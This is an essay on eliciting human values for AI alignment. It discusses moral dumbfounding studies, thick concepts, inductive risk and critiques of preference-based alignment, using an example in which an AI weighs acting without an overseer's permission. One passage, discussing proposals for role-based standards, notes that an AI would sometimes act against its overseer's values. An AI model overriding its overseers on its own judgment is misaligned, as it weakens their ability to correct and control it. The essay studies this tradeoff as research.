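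People may not know which sort of rule they hold. In one survey of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues asked whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt or "inherently wrong". Of those who chose "inherently wrong", 70.8% appealed to bad consequences in general when asked for a further reason. The follow-up question may have prompted some of these answers, but the result suggests that a developer shouldn't treat "it's just wrong" as proof that a rule has nothing to do with predictions.

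### Raters who are told to assume that an act is harmless

Ana's and Ben's questions work only if people accept the suppositions in them. Psychologists have tested whether people do, using acts that seem wrong but are stipulated to harm nobody.

In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues gave 31 students a story about an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only 20% of the students said at first that this was acceptable. After an interviewer countered their objections by pointing out that no harm had occurred, the figure rose only to 32%. Many of the others eventually said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and took it as evidence that moral judgments come from feelings, with the reasons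 added afterwards.

Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students had reasons but didn't believe the story. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep the secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

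The researchers then interviewed 28 students the way Haidt had. Of the 21 who disapproved, none changed their verdict. The average number of reasons they selected from a list fell from 2.04 to 0.28 once the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, and 15 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of the inconsistent students said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

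A third study used the same 53 students who answered the survey about norms. Only 14 of them both believed the act was harmless and thought harmless violations were acceptable. Of those 14, only one still personally disapproved of the act and couldn't reconcile that with his other answers.

The samples were small groups of students, and the strict test excludes anyone who expects harm, even those who expect it only because they already disapprove. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people may infer that an act is harmful because they think it is wrong, much as the essays on capital punishment changed readers' beliefs about its effects. But they show convincingly that people can argue from a stipulation without believing it.

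If Haidt is right about some judgments, a rater will go on disapproving whatever the forecast, and the developer has to decide whether to respect a feeling the rater can't give a reason for. If Royzman and colleagues are right, a rater who agrees to "assume a 2% risk" may still be judging by their own estimate. Suppose the developer tells Ben to assume 2%, and he agrees but still judges by his own 12% and scores the plan 4. The developer will conclude that Ben takes 5 points off for acting without permission, as Ana does. The developer will then have recorded Ben's distrust of the forecast as one of his values, and later improvements in forecasting won't correct the error. The developer should therefore ask raters afterwards whether they believed the forecast, as Royzman and colleagues did.

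Telling raters that only harm matters may also lead them to withhold other objections. Ten of the students interviewed had objected to incest as a violation of a moral rule, which the absence of harm doesn't refute, but seven of them later said they had no strong reason. Some seem to have decided that such objections were irrelevant to the conversation. Busy raters may also be worse at giving reasons. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, cites a follow-up by Haidt's group in which an extra mental task made people more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgments.

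### Words that describe and evaluate at once

An overseer who cares about how the AI behaves will describe outcomes with words such as "cruel" or "honest". The philosopher Bernard Williams called these thick concepts because they both describe an action and evaluate it. Hilary Putnam used "cruel" to argue that facts and values can't be fully separated. A historian who calls a king cruel is describing his conduct and condemning it.

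Suppose an overseer assigns −15 to "the AI treats staff cruelly", and a forecaster gives this a 2% chance. The forecaster may have counted only threats and insults, while the overseer would also count publishing a daily list of the slowest workers. Even a forecaster that foresaw every event would have to judge which ones were cruel, so its probability would depend on a value judgment as well as on factual beliefs.

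Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare, thought one could divide words like "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude towards it. The forecaster could then predict the description and leave the attitude to the overseer. Williams doubted that anyone could apply such a word correctly to new cases without understanding the evaluative outlook behind it. In practice, the forecaster can report that the AI would publish the list and let the overseer decide whether that is cruel. If the overseer can't judge every event, a model can predict how they would use the word. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think large language models may already approximate the meaning of many such concepts.

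Values can also affect forecasts of plainly factual matters. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence is never conclusive, he reasoned, and how much scientists should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes "inductive risk."

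A forecaster might report that plan A has "no significant risk" when the risk is 5%. This does no harm to an overseer who values the side effect at −20, since plan A still scores 8.5. But for an overseer who values it at −200, plan A scores −0.5 and is acceptable only below a risk of about 1.9%, so the report has replaced that overseer's idea of "significant" with the forecaster's. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others, which is how belief substitution works. Rudner had already objected that stating a probability means accepting that it is the right one. Reporting 5% solves the problem of the word "significant", but someone still has to decide when to stop checking that estimate, and this should depend on how much the overseer has to lose.

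### Alternatives to preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that difficulties like these are reasons to stop treating preferences as the basis of alignment. The approach they criticise, which they call "preferentist", models people as roughly maximising a utility function, treats expected utility as the standard of rationality, and tries to make AI satisfy one person's preferences or an aggregate of many people's. Their main objection is that a preference is only a ranking of one option above another. People construct these rankings from reasons and values, and a system that doesn't know the reasons will be bad at predicting what they would endorse in a new situation. Ana and Ben, for example, have the same preference today but would disagree as soon as the forecasts improved.

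They also argue that some values can't be put on one scale. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one nor find them equally good. Representing this takes a range of utilities rather than a single one. Suppose Ana can say only that acting without permission lowers the score by between 2 and 8. At a 2% chance of objection, starting now scores between 1 and 7, and the developer can't tell whether it beats waiting. If a better forecast raises the chance to 10%, the score falls to between −3 and 3, so the AI should wait whichever penalty in Ana's range is used. Belief substitution can therefore settle some choices for people whose values are incomplete, and the developer can return the others to the overseer.

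Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each value, such as honesty or safety, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then decides. A developer could use this model to correct a mistaken judgment of safety without changing the judgment of honesty. But the model has more unknowns than a single utility function, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal them.

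They propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. In the workshop case, the owner would have a say in whether an AI may start without asking, instead of having to rely on Ana's scruples. This protects people whom the overseer might ignore, but the AI will sometimes go against the overseer's values even when the overseer has every fact right.

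*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this critique and adds that current training methods treat people's preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as uniform and unchanging. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value", which would give values an explicit structure that includes the reasons for them. A ranking of honesty above lying can't show that someone values honesty because it enables trust. If a model stored this reason, a developer would know which judgments to reconsider if the facts about trust changed. Edelman and colleagues argue that written principles such as "be helpful" don't solve the problem, because the text doesn't determine whether helping a student with a take-home exam means giving the answers.

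One of their examples is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. The questions are meant to elicit values such as compassion rather than slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria for choice that are "not merely instrumental", so the method should record Ana's respect for permission and exclude Ben's precaution.

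This method depends on people knowing which of their criteria are instrumental, but most of the students who called norm violations inherently wrong then justified that judgment by the consequences. An interviewer could make the method more reliable by asking anyone who cites a rule whether they would keep it if the harm they fear were certain not to happen. The interviewer could then ask whether they had really been able to believe the harm wouldn't happen. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.
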